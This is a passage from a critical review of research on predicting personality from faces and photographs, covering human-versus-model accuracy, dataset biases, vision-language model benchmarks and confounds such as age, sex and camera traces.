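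Little and Perrett (2007), in *Using composite images to assess accuracy in personality attribution to faces*, found that judges were more accurate than chance, particularly for conscientiousness and extraversion. Kramer and Ward, in *Internal facial features are signals of personality and health*, showed raters only the inner part of women's composite faces, and the raters could still tell high from low on four of the five traits.

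Blending faces makes the task easier because it reduces the differences between individuals while keeping the difference between the groups. Suppose smile width correlates at 0.2 with extraversion. If the high scorers average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion and the low scorers 1.5 below it, their average smiles differ by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations. When one person is picked at random from each group, the extravert has the wider smile only 67% of the time, because smiles vary for many other reasons. Blending 15 faces from each group shrinks that other variation by a factor of √15, so the extraverted composite has the wider smile 95% of the time.

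Accuracy on composites provides little evidence of how often people judge strangers correctly, because the people they meet have individual faces, not composite ones. Jaeger and colleagues add that showing two composites side by side draws attention to small differences that raters might otherwise miss. They also point out that many composites combine only a few faces, so one group may by chance contain more people with a friendly-looking mouth, and every rater will see the same difference. Even if a hundred raters agree about one pair of composites, their agreement is only one test of whether personality shows in faces.

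### Whether people know when they are right

The students in the Dutch study could not tell their good judgements from their bad ones, which makes low average accuracy a bigger problem. They rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 9 and were fairly confident, with an average of 6.3. But they were no more accurate when they felt more confident, and the more confident students were no better at judging than the others.

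A second study by the same researchers used a simpler task and offered participants prizes for knowing when their judgments were right. An earlier draft, *The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2020), describes the procedure. The researchers used photographs of 280 students to make 1,260 different pairs of faces. They showed pairs to 423 American online workers and asked which person was more extraverted. After each of 90 choices, the worker could keep ten coins or bet them on being right.

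The workers chose correctly 51.1% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. A correlation of 0.24 would have put 58% of pairs in the right order. The workers did no better on pairs who differed greatly in extraversion than on pairs who were nearly alike, which suggests that they did not detect even a faint signal. They were also right equally often whether or not they had bet. *How accurate are your first impressions?*, a later summary by Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, reports that the workers expected to be right 63% of the time and that 84% of them overestimated their own accuracy.

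Such confidence is also common outside the laboratory. In *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people whether they could learn something about a stranger's character from a passport photograph. About 52% believed at least somewhat that they could.

Even a weak statistical model has a modest advantage, because its user can pick out the extreme predictions, which are more accurate. At a correlation of 0.24 between predicted and measured scores, a model correctly classifies 58% of all people as above or below the median on a trait, and 62% of those whose predictions fall in the top or bottom quarter. Selecting these people doesn't require a questionnaire, whereas selecting the top and bottom quarters on the trait itself does.

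### 23 raters against a model

Segalin and colleagues tested human raters and a model on the same profile pictures, taken from 150 Facebook users in the top and bottom quarters of extraversion and neuroticism. Online, 23 raters scored each picture from 1 (introverted or emotionally stable) to 5 (extraverted or neurotic). The researchers converted each rater's scores to high or low for each trait and averaged the raters' accuracy. They trained the model, which combines neural network features with simpler measurements of the picture, on the remaining users.

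The average rater judged 60% of the users correctly on extraversion and 58% on neuroticism, compared with 68% and 69% for the model. The researchers conclude that the model was significantly more accurate, and give the amount of information a computer can store and people's motivational biases as possible reasons. They do not report a test statistic for the difference.

With 150 pictures, the model's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points. It led the average rater by 8 points on extraversion (about two standard errors) and 11 points on neuroticism (nearly three). So the model probably beat the average rater, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

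The same model scored only 62% on extraversion and 60% on neuroticism in the researchers' main tests, which used about 1,600 pictures each. If those figures are its true accuracy, scoring 68% on a sample of 150 is moderately lucky, and scoring 69% has a probability of roughly 1%. The researchers could train on slightly more pictures for the comparison with raters, which may have helped a little. The 150 users may also have been unusually easy to classify. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose one set of people from the extremes of two traits. If most of them were either outgoing and calm or shy and anxious, any clue to one trait would have helped both the model and the raters judge the other.

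The model had also learned from several thousand pictures labelled with the correct class. The raters had no labelled examples or feedback, so they had to guess how neuroticism, as the questionnaire measured it, might show in a profile picture and where the line between the two classes lay. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from training on this particular task. Studying a few hundred labelled pictures for an hour might improve the raters' performance, but the experiment did not test this.

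The comparison also depends on using the average single rater. The researchers say they computed both the best rater's accuracy and the average, but their results table gives only one figure per trait. Even if all 23 raters were equally able, chance differences would put the best rater's expected accuracy on extraversion at about 67%, one percentage point below the model's.

### What the 23 raters might have achieved together

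The paper does not report how accurate the raters' pooled judgement was, but it reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.34 for extraversion and 0.26 for neuroticism. If alpha is used as the correlation between two raters, the formulas above give an estimate of the pooled accuracy. This estimate is this report's own, not a result of the experiment.

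1. Under a quartile split, 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 and 58% to about 0.16. These are the correlations for a single rater.
2. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of 23 pooled raters. For extraversion it is 23 × 0.34 / (1 + 22 × 0.34) = 0.92, and for neuroticism 23 × 0.26 / (1 + 22 × 0.26) = 0.89.
3. Pooling multiplies the correlation by the square root of this reliability divided by alpha, which is √(0.92/0.34) = 1.65 for extraversion and √(0.89/0.26) = 1.85 for neuroticism.
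4. The pooled correlations are therefore 0.20 × 1.65 = 0.33 and 0.16 × 1.85 = 0.30.
5. Converted back to accuracy under a quartile split, these are about 67% for extraversion and 65% for neuroticism.

| Judge | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Average single rater | 60% | 58% |
| 5 pooled raters (estimate) | 65% | 63% |
| 23 pooled raters (estimate) | 67% | 65% |
| Model, same 150 users | 68% | 69% |
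| Model, larger tests | 62% | 60% |

The model's lead shrinks to one point on extraversion and four on neuroticism against the pooled raters, both well within the margin of error. If its results on the larger tests are a better guide, it would be about two points ahead of the average rater and about five behind the pooled raters. This assumes that the 150 users were not also easier than usual for people to judge.

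The estimate could be somewhat off in either direction. Alpha counts one rater's consistently higher scores as disagreement, so the correlation between raters may be above 0.34, which would make pooling less useful. But turning a score from 1 to 5 into a choice between two classes loses information that an average would keep, so pooling may also be more useful than estimated. Even an unlimited number of raters would gain only about another point, because pooling cannot remove the mistakes that raters share.

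Segalin and colleagues could settle this with data they already have, by averaging each picture's 23 scores and splitting the users at the middle of those averages.

### The face network and the average stranger

Kachur and colleagues claim that their network does better than the average person who rates a stranger after meeting them face to face. Their study had no human raters, so they compared the network's mean correlation with self-ratings, 0.24, to the range of −0.01 to 0.29 that a meta-analysis found for strangers' ratings.

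The network's average lies inside that range, so even at face value the claim can't hold for every trait. The strangers in the meta-analysis also judged people from different samples, who had answered different questionnaires. Scores on Kachur and colleagues' fairly long questionnaire may have been easier to predict than scores on some of those. The network had trained on more than 11,000 people recruited the same way as those in the test, and it averaged its predictions over all of a person's photographs. Strangers who meet someone have no such training, but they can hear the person talk.

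How the network compares with human raters depends on the trait and on which of the older photograph studies is used. The network's average of 0.24 is well above the 0.13 that raters reached with neutral faces in Penton-Voak and colleagues' study, and about equal to the 0.25 that raters reached with freely posed photographs in Naumann and colleagues' study. For extraversion, the network reached 0.19 for men and 0.27 for women, while raters in three of the four older studies reached 0.24 to 0.42. For conscientiousness, the network reached 0.36 for men and 0.34 for women, while no group of raters in those studies exceeded 0.16.

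The weaker result for extraversion may reflect the exclusion of expressive faces. The difference in conscientiousness could mean that the network uses facial cues that people overlook, such as signs of age or grooming, or that it responds to lighting and camera quality, which people would ignore when judging character. Having people rate the same test photographs could help separate these explanations. If they also judged conscientiousness accurately, the cue would be one that people can see and use.

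For neutral faces, the network may well be more accurate than a typical stranger, since the raters in the Dutch study were close to chance. This is still a guess, because the network and human raters have not judged the same people.

### A model that reads Likes, and a test with political views

Both papers had a well-known precedent in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which predicted people's Big Five scores from the pages and products they had liked on Facebook. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. Segalin and colleagues say their result supports this finding.

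The two results are largely unrelated. The model in the 2015 study used Likes rather than pictures, and it outperformed friends who drew on what they knew of the person. Someone may have hundreds of Likes, which record interests in music, books and politics, so a model can learn far more from them than from one photograph. The study shows that a computer with enough behavioural data can predict someone's questionnaire answers better than a friend can, but it does not show how well a computer can judge personality from a face.

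A study of political orientation used a better design. In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory, controlling expression, head position and self-presentation. People and an algorithm then judged the same photographs. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, the human judgements correlated with the participants' political orientation at 0.21 and the algorithm's predictions at 0.22. With 591 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the difference is too small to show that the algorithm was more accurate.

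The algorithm's correlation rose to 0.31 when it could also use age, gender and ethnicity. Comparing that figure with the human 0.21 would have made the algorithm seem clearly better, but much of its lead would have come from demographic information that the human figure excluded. The same could easily happen in personality research, where age and sex are related to several traits. However, political orientation is not one of the Big Five, and people may have more practice at guessing it.

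### What a fair comparison needs

Human raters and the model should judge the same photographs, all of people who were not in the model's training data. If the model uses three photographs of each person, the raters should see all three. The sample should include people with average scores, since they are most of the people anyone would want to assess. Researchers should also report the raters' and the model's results with age and sex controlled.

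The sample should also include far more than 150 photographed people. If pooled ratings correlate with a trait at 0.20, a model's predictions correlate with it at 0.25, and the ratings and predictions correlate with each other at 0.3, researchers would need about 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy. With the 1,245 people in Kachur and colleagues' test set, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09, which would be enough to check the striking result for conscientiousness.

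The appropriate human benchmark depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer asking whether software would do better than one recruiter glancing at an application photograph needs the accuracy of single raters, ideally recruiters. A scientist asking whether a photograph contains information that people can't see needs pooled ratings from a panel, and should first train some of its members on labelled examples. Raters should come from the same country as the people in the photographs, because a model trained on local data has learned what local hairstyles and clothes tend to mean.

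Researchers could also test whether adding the model's output improves predictions made from the panel's ratings. They would predict questionnaire scores from the pooled ratings alone, then from the ratings and the model's output together, and compare the accuracy of both predictions on new people. If accuracy rises, the model's output contains information missing from the ratings, even if the model and the panel are equally accurate on their own.

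## Predicting the impressions of observers

Many computer scientists train models to predict attributed personality, the traits that observers ascribe to a person. Impressions matter even when they are wrong, because people act on them. Jacques Junior and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged how competent US Senate candidates looked. The candidate judged more competent won 72.4% of the time.

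Models usually score much higher on attributed traits than on self-reported ones, mainly because impressions are an easier target.

### Two sets of labels for the same Flickr users

Few collections of pictures come with both self-ratings and observers' ratings. One that does is PsychoFlickr, which covers 300 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr. Segalin, Perina and colleagues, in *The Pictures we Like are our Image*, used it to predict both kinds of score from the same pictures. (Segalin also led the study of Facebook profile pictures.)

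For each user, the collection has 200 pictures chosen at random from those the user had marked as favourites. The pictures reflect the user's taste and need not show the user. The users answered the ten-item BFI-10 about themselves. Twelve Italian judges, who knew none of the users, looked through each set of 200 pictures and answered the same ten questions about that user. The attributed score is the average of the judges' scores.

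The researchers measured 82 aesthetic features of each picture and divided each feature's values into six levels. They then used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, to find feature levels that tend to occur in the same pictures. The most successful method summarised how these topics were distributed over a user's pictures and used linear regression to predict a trait score from the summary. The researchers tested it on each user after training it on the other 299.

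The best correlation was 0.68 for a trait attributed by observers and 0.26 for a self-assessed one. These correspond to 46% and 7% of the variance, or to about 74% and 58% accuracy in predicting whether a person scores above or below the median.

The individual features show the same gap. Of the 410 correlations between the 82 features and the five attributed traits, 48.5% were significant at the 5% level. For the self-assessed traits, only 8.3% were significant, or about 34, when chance alone would produce about 20. The number of faces in a user's favourite pictures correlated at 0.53 with attributed extraversion, while the number of faces in a Facebook profile picture correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion.

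In *Social profiling through image understanding*, Segalin, Cheng and Cristani (2017) later replaced the hand-designed features with a convolutional network. They report that the network outperformed earlier methods, and describe predicting attributed traits as learning "a sort of wisdom of the crowds".

### Why impressions are easier to predict

The judges knew nothing about the users except their favourite pictures, and the model analysed the same pictures. Any consistent difference between the judges' ratings of two users must therefore come from something in the pictures. When the users rated themselves, they could draw on their memories and feelings, much of which may not show in the pictures they like. Segalin, Perina and colleagues explain their results this way, but add that non-aesthetic features might predict self-ratings better.

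The judges also shared assumptions about what the pictures meant. They apparently took a liking for pictures of people as a sign of extraversion, and they gave users who liked vivid colours higher ratings for agreeableness (0.40) and lower ones for neuroticism (−0.55). Because these two traits so often had opposite correlations with the same feature, the researchers suspect that the judges were mainly deciding whether the person seemed nice.

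Averaging ratings across judges makes the target even easier to predict. Individual judges agreed only weakly, sharing 8% of the variance in their ratings for openness and 28% for extraversion. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 12 such judges has a reliability of about 0.51 for openness and 0.82 for extraversion. Of the attributed traits, the model predicted extraversion best and openness worst.

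A little algebra shows how little a high score on impressions implies about self-reports. Suppose that a model's predictions correlate at *m* with observers' ratings, and that those ratings correlate at *c* with self-reports. The correlation between the predictions and the self-reports can then be anywhere in the range

*mc* ± √((1 − *m*²)(1 − *c*²))

Penton-Voak and colleagues' raters had an average accuracy of 0.13 with neutral faces. With *c* = 0.13 and *m* = 0.68, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If its predictions reflect only the observers' ratings and unrelated error, its expected accuracy is *mc*, or 0.09. A model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would have an accuracy of 0.13.

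The PsychoFlickr judges may have been much more accurate than that. An earlier analysis of the collection found agreement of 0.32 to 0.55 between attributed and self-assessed traits, depending on the trait. If these figures are correlations, the judges predicted the users' self-ratings better than the model did. A model that matched the judges at 0.68 and had no other information would then reach 0.22 to 0.37 against the self-ratings, so the judges' impressions could account for all of the actual model's 0.26.

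Researchers' terms don't always make clear what they are predicting. Jacques Junior and colleagues list Dhall and Hoey's study of Twitter profile pictures under personality impressions, although its labels came from an analysis of the users' tweets, not from self-reports or the impressions of people who saw the pictures.

### ChaLearn First Impressions

Most recent work on attributed personality uses video. The largest commonly used dataset, ChaLearn First Impressions, has 10,000 clips of 15 seconds each, cut from 3,060 YouTube videos that each show one person talking to the camera. Online workers watched pairs of clips and chose which person showed more of a trait, and an algorithm turned these choices into scores from 0 to 1. Because the workers compared two people, they did not have to decide what a score of 0.3 means.

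Researchers who use this dataset usually report an "accuracy" that is one minus the average absolute error. In the first ChaLearn competition, the top three entries scored 91.3%, 91.2% and 91.1%. Readers could mistake these scores for near-perfect performance if they take accuracy to mean the share of people classified correctly.

However, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019), in *Background Hardly Matters*, point out that a model can get an average error of 0.12 by giving everyone the mean of the training scores. That is an accuracy of 88% without using the clips. The winning entry's error was therefore only a little over a quarter lower than the error from guessing the mean.

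If the scores are roughly normal and the predictions are scaled to minimise error, a correlation of *r* reduces the average error from 0.12 to 0.12 × √(1 − *r*²). This gives an approximate conversion:

| Correlation with the workers' scores | Average error | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing the mean) | 0.120 | 88.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.118 | 88.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.104 | 89.6% |
| 0.69 | 0.087 | 91.3% |
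| 0.90 | 0.052 | 94.8% |

The winning score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is good for predicting impressions. But accuracy barely distinguishes a weak model from a useless one. A correlation of 0.2, typical of studies that predict questionnaire scores from pictures, would raise accuracy by just 0.2 points. Ras and colleagues also found very high accuracies alongside very low correlations, especially for agreeableness, where the workers' scores vary little.

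*Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (Masumura, Orihashi and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for another dataset, 10,100 self-introduction videos by 1,010 Japanese participants. Five observers rated each test video to provide the target scores, and another five rated it as a human comparison for the model. For neuroticism, the second panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the first panel's and an accuracy of 92.1%. A model that used only the speaker's face had a correlation of 0.29 and an accuracy of 93.3%. The model scored higher than the second panel on accuracy, the ChaLearn measure, despite its much lower correlation, probably because its predictions stayed closer to the average.

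Using sound, pictures and transcribed words, the same team's model had correlations of 0.59 to 0.76, about as high as the second panel's. Most of this accuracy came from the voice and words. With only the face, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.45. The test set has 57 people, so these figures are imprecise.

### Overlapping clips and shared prejudice

The original ChaLearn test is also easier than it should be. Ras and colleagues found that 83% of the test clips came from the same videos as clips in the training set, so a network can do well on many of them by recognising the person or the room.

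The researchers divided the clips again so that no video appeared in both the training and test sets, and trained three networks on single frames. All three predicted impressions better from the face than from the background. Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation, significantly in two of the networks. The background alone still predicted impressions to some extent, but the researchers had removed only the face, so parts of the body could remain in view.

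The target also includes the workers' prejudices. Jacques Junior and colleagues summarise an analysis of the dataset by Escalante and colleagues, who found that the workers favoured women on every trait except agreeableness and were more willing to invite them to a job interview. The workers also had a weaker bias in favour of white people and against African Americans. The average of the 100 faces with the highest extraversion scores looked like a woman, while the average of the 100 with the lowest looked like a man.

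A model that reproduces these biases will score higher on this dataset than one that corrects them. Employers who use such a model to screen applicants would automate the first impressions of anonymous online workers, even if the output is labeled as the applicant's personality.

### Vision-language models and visible evidence

Users can also ask a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, about the personality of a person in a video. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such models, 13 proprietary and 14 with openly available weights, on MM-OCEAN, a benchmark published in May 2026. They examined whether models that gave the right trait score could also find the behaviour that supported it.

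The benchmark uses 1,104 ChaLearn clips and has three tasks. First, the model rates the person on each trait, from "very low" to "very high". Second, it explains its ratings, and another language model grades the explanation out of ten. Third, it answers 5,320 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about visible cues such as when a person's expression changes or what their mouth is doing at 12.6 seconds.

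To write the questions, the researchers had a language model list small behaviours in each clip, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause. Twenty-four trained annotators checked the lists, accepting 78% of the entries and correcting or deleting most of the rest. Language models then linked the behaviours to the trait scores and drafted the questions. The researchers discarded any question that two models could answer without the video, and experts reviewed the others.

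| Model | Ratings exactly right | Average error, in levels | Cue questions right | Passed all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 0.42 | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 0.50 | 70.6% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 0.51 | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9% | 0.53 | 36.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 0.59 | 49.7% | 16.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 36.0% | 0.87 | 16.7% | 0.0% |
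| Always answering "medium" | 47.5% | 0.57 | – | – |

The last row is not in the paper's results, which compare the models' ratings with random guessing at 20%. But the paper's figures show that 47.5% of the correct ratings are "medium", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 47.5% of the time. Eight of the 27 models were right less often than this, and only about a third had a lower average error than such a program. Gemini 3 Flash clearly extracted some information about the workers' impressions, but many of the others did about as well as a constant answer, or worse.

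Kang and colleagues define the "Prejudice Rate" as the share of a model's correct ratings that it made without an adequate grasp of the cues. They count a model's ratings of a clip as correct if at least three of the five traits are right, and its grasp of the cues as adequate if it answers at least half of the cue questions correctly. The rate averaged 51%, and was 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88% for GPT-4o-mini.

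The name overstates what the test can show. If the five traits were unrelated, always answering "medium" would produce a correct set of ratings for about 45% of the clips, so many of the ungrounded successes could come from luck and cautious middle answers. A model that does poorly on the cue questions will also have a high rate, whatever its ratings are based on. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' design may contribute.

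The questions also don't show why the online workers rated people as they did. The language model that wrote the trait analyses was given the workers' scores and asked to find behaviour that fitted them. If the workers thought someone agreeable because she was young and pretty, the analysis might still attribute her score to her raised eyebrows.

The paper is also inconsistent about what it measures. It introduces the task as inferring a person's "stable psychological characteristics" and expresses hope for models that genuinely understand the people they observe. Only the limitations section makes clear that the target is apparent personality from short clips.

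### GlanceFace and votes on famous people

GlanceFace, described in *Knowing You at First Glance* (July 2026), uses only faces and predicts Myers-Briggs types instead of the Big Five. These 16 types come from four two-way choices, such as introversion or extraversion and thinking or feeling. The model combines a face-recognition network with a general numerical description of the picture from a vision-language model.

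The researchers took photographs from four public face collections and personality types from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on the personalities of well-known people. They gave more weight to people with many votes and to clear majorities, so a 95:5 vote counted for more than a 55:45 one. They trained the model on 568,675 images of 3,092 people, an average of 184 each, and tested it on 216 other people.

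Using all of a person's images, GlanceFace predicted which of 16 types voters had chosen for 26.4% of people, compared with 22.2% for the best of the other networks tested, a difference of nine people. Using a single image, it matched the voters' choice 18.8% of the time. Its accuracy on the four choices that make up a type was 63% for introversion or extraversion, 77% for sensing or intuition, and 73% for each of the other two.

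Chance is also too weak a baseline for these figures. The paper does not state how common each type is, but its accuracies and F1 scores together imply that at least 71% of the test group fell on the same side of the sensing–intuition choice. The 77% accuracy is therefore at most six points better than assigning everyone the more common type.

The labels don't quite match the stated aim of modeling first impressions formed from the face alone, because people who vote on an actor's personality may have seen the actor's films and interviews. The model may then be predicting the actor's public reputation from what the face reveals about age, sex or the kind of roles the actor plays.

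The researchers describe the predictions as impressions, but they suggest that a robot or software agent could use them to build an initial profile of a new user and decide how to talk to that user. The agent would then be treating an impression as a fact about the user.

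## What the predictions may be based on

A model that predicts trait scores better than chance for new people uses something in their photographs that correlates with their questionnaire answers. This could be jaw width, a faint smile, age or the make of their phone. Training favours any feature that reduces error, so accuracy alone doesn't show which features the model uses.

Several of the explanations below could be true at once, because weak cues can combine to give a more accurate prediction. If cues are unrelated to one another, the squares of their correlations with a trait sum to the square of their combined correlation. Six such cues that each correlate at 0.1 with a trait, and so each explain only 1% of its variance, would together correlate with it at √(6 × 0.01), or about 0.24, which is the average accuracy of Kachur and colleagues' face network.

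### Causes that would shape the face

Kachur and colleagues give four reasons to expect a link between faces and personality. One is that genes affect both. They cite studies that tie genes to face shape, and others that attribute 30% to 60% of the variation in Big Five scores to genetic differences.

Both findings could be true without any link between facial features and personality traits. Height and blood group are both inherited, but height is a poor predictor of blood group. A genetic link between face and trait depends on their genetic correlation, the extent to which the same genetic differences affect both. The correlation that genes produce between a facial feature and a trait equals the genetic correlation multiplied by the square roots of the two heritabilities. If the feature were entirely heritable and the trait's heritability were 0.45, the genetic correlation would have to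 be about 0.36 for genes alone to produce a correlation of 0.24, but it could also be zero.

If the predictions work because the same genes affect both face and personality, one twin's face should predict the other twin's personality, and more accurately for identical than for fraternal twins. Researchers could also check whether, within pairs of brothers or sisters, the sibling with the higher predicted score has the higher questionnaire score. Because siblings have the same ancestry, this would control for its effect on facial features and for the differences in culture and upbringing that often go with it.

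A second proposed cause of the link between facial appearance and personality is hormones. Testosterone and oestrogen affect skull growth, and they may also affect how competitive or dominant someone is. If they explain the link, it should shrink when researchers control for hormone levels. Controlling for adult levels may not be enough to test this, because part of the proposed effect occurs before birth.

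Other people's reactions could also link faces to personality. Someone who looks hostile may meet with suspicion for years and become hostile as a result. Kachur and colleagues cite long-term studies that found such self-fulfilling effects, and also the opposite, in which people come to defy the expectations their looks create. Studies of identical twins can't separate this explanation from shared genes, because the twins look alike and therefore attract similar treatment. Better evidence would come from following children to see whether their faces predict later changes in personality, or from comparing societies with different stereotypes about faces, since the link should vary with the stereotype if treatment is the cause.

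Finally, habitual expressions may leave wrinkles or build up facial muscles. If so, the link between personality and facial appearance should be weak in young adults and grow stronger with age. The Shanghai scans were mostly of people in their early twenties and still showed correlations, though weak ones, which fits the wrinkle explanation poorly.

### Causes that lie in the photograph or the sample

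People's choices of pose, grooming and picture may reflect their personality. To measure how much these choices contribute to a model's predictions, researchers could photograph people under fixed conditions and also collect pictures those people chose themselves. If the model can predict personality from the chosen pictures but not from the standardised ones, it is probably not relying on facial structure. If it can do so from both, it could still be relying on slight differences in head angle or expression.

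A face also shows age and sex, and often ethnicity, which can all correlate with questionnaire scores. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.25 with age, and that a network's estimate of age correlates at 0.8 with true age. The network's predictions could then correlate at 0.20 with conscientiousness from its age estimate alone. Researchers can account for this by predicting the trait from demographics first, then measuring how much the photograph adds. Kachur and colleagues used separate models for men and women, which accounts for sex. Their volunteers also gave their ages, so the researchers could still check how much accuracy remains after controlling for age.

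A model can use accidents of recording as easily as any other cue, although they are the least interesting explanation psychologically. Phones differ in their lenses, sensors and processing software, and people with different phones may differ in personality. In the 2017 study of Facebook pictures, predictions from the bytes of the image file alone were slightly more accurate than chance. Researchers could rule out such effects by photographing everyone with the same camera, or test for them by photographing each person with several phones and checking whether the predicted score changes.

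### 349 attributes from one set of faces

*A megastudy on the predictability of personal information from facial images* (Tkachenko and Jedidi, 2023) compared many of these cues in one sample. The study surveyed 969 people, about three-quarters of them women, through a commercial panel and Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Each person answered questions for 30 to 40 minutes and submitted three photographs of their face. The final collection had 2,646 images.

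The questions covered what marketers want to know, including income, health, religion, personality, media habits and favourite brands. The researchers converted the answers into 349 yes/no attributes, such as whether someone prefers an iPhone to a Samsung Galaxy.

Two convolutional networks each turned a cropped face into 2,048 numbers. One was trained to recognise objects, and the researchers retrained its last layers on their own data. The other was trained to recognise faces. Singular value decomposition reduced the combined 4,096 numbers to 500, and a separate linear regression predicted each attribute from these. The researchers divided the people into five groups, keeping all of a person's images in the same group. They tested the model on each group after training it on the other four, and repeated this 20 times with new divisions.

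From the images alone, the model predicted 82 of the 349 attributes, or 23%, significantly better than chance.

Testing so many attributes under the same conditions counters two kinds of selection. Researchers who study a single attribute usually choose one they expect to show in the face, so they may overlook others. They are also more likely to publish a success than a failure. If twenty teams each study an attribute that is unrelated to faces, on average one will get a result that passes the usual 5% significance threshold, and readers may never hear about the other nineteen. Tkachenko and Jedidi chose their questions to cover a wide range and reported the results for all 349 attributes, including the 267 that failed.

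With 349 tests, some would succeed by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × rank/349, and accepts that result and all those before it. The last accepted result was the 82nd, with a threshold of about 0.012. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results, or about four of the 82, should be false positives.

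This correction protects against chance findings but not against confounding. If iPhone owners differ from other people, a model that recognises iPhone pictures will still pass the corrected test, however many attributes the researchers try. The two groups of volunteers were another possible confound. Women made up about 82% of the commercial panel but only 37% of the Mechanical Turk group, and the model could partly predict which group a person came from. It could therefore predict, to some extent, any attribute that differed between the groups.

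Failing the test is also weak evidence that an attribute can't be predicted. Tkachenko and Jedidi list some attributes with an AUC of 0.57 as significant and others with 0.60 as not significant. For a trait split at the median, a correlation of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.59, so the study could easily have missed personality effects as large as those usually reported for photographs.

### What the pictures added to age, gender and race

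Tkachenko and Jedidi name neurotic personality among the 82 attributes they could predict from the images alone. Most of these attributes outside the top 20 had an AUC of about 0.6, so the AUC for neuroticism is probably similar. Under a median split, an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is similar to what Kachur and colleagues found.

This model did not control for demographics, so the researchers started again with only the age, gender and race that people had stated in the survey. These predicted 92 attributes, more than the images had. Adding eleven simple measurements of the face, such as its width, width-to-height ratio and average colour, raised the number to 114. Then adding the features from the neural networks raised it to 127.

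Adding the images increased the number of predictable attributes by 35, or 38%, but improved accuracy only slightly. Across all 349 attributes, the average AUC rose from 0.577 with demographics alone to 0.579 with the simple measurements and 0.586 with the network features.

| Attribute | What the researchers added | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Simple face measurements | 0.65 | 0.66 |
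| Starts quarrels (reverse-scored) | Simple face measurements | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Tends to be disorganised (reverse-scored) | Network features | 0.56 (not significant) | 0.58 |
| Body fitness | Simple face measurements | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Smokes too much | Network features | 0.52 (not significant) | 0.59 |
| Prefers iPhone to Galaxy | Network features | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Answered the survey in Safari on an iPhone | Network features | 0.69 | 0.85 |

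The first three rows are the Big Five results among the 25 largest gains at each step. Age, gender and race alone predicted agreeableness with an AUC of 0.65. Under a median split, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, which is higher than Kachur and colleagues' network achieved in their own sample. Adding the face measurements raised the AUC by one point. Neuroticism does not appear among the largest gains at either step, and a model that recognised age and sex might have predicted it about as well.

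### Cameras, weight, skin and beards

The gains were by far the largest for phones and browsers. From the image alone, the model predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether someone had answered the survey in Safari on an iPhone. Bone structure can't plausibly explain this. Tkachenko and Jedidi suspect that the networks detected traces left by the phone's camera or software. They cite earlier research that identified individual phones from a single image, which is possible because every sensor has its own pattern of irregularities. They are not certain of this explanation, and owners of different phones may also take selfies differently.

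The researchers looked for other cues in three ways. They first correlated simple measurements with the attributes. People who described themselves as fit had narrower faces (−0.12) and lower width-to-height ratios (−0.15). People who said they get nervous easily had slightly brighter faces in the images (0.07 to 0.09). The network feature most strongly related to heavy smoking (0.12) was also related to being over 50 (0.18) and to being religious (0.12). The researchers interpret this feature as a sign of ageing skin.

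The researchers then covered one square of the image at a time, using an 8 × 8 grid, and measured how much accuracy fell. The mouth mattered most for predicting nervousness, while predictions of fitness depended on the whole face. This method can miss a cue that is present throughout the image, as a camera's sensor pattern may be, because the model can still find it in the uncovered squares.

The third method works in the opposite direction and reconstructs the images from the attributes. The researchers modelled each greyscale image *X* as

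*X* ≈ *P*₀ + *P*₁*y*₁ + *P*₂*y*₂ + … + *P*₃₄₉*y*₃₄₉

where each *y* is 1 if the person has the attribute and 0 otherwise. *P*₀ is a base image, and every other *P* is an "imprint" that shows where images of people with that attribute are lighter or darker, holding the other attributes constant. A penalty on the size of the imprints pushes unnecessary values to zero, so an attribute with no visible effect should have a blank imprint.

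The imprint for fitness had dark cheeks, and the one for religiosity highlighted the beard area. Attributes with stronger imprints tended to be easier to predict (r = 0.56). This is why Tkachenko and Jedidi name body mass, skin and facial hair, together with camera traces, as the leading cues beyond demographics. The method detects only simple differences in brightness, and about two-thirds of the variation in predictability remained unexplained.

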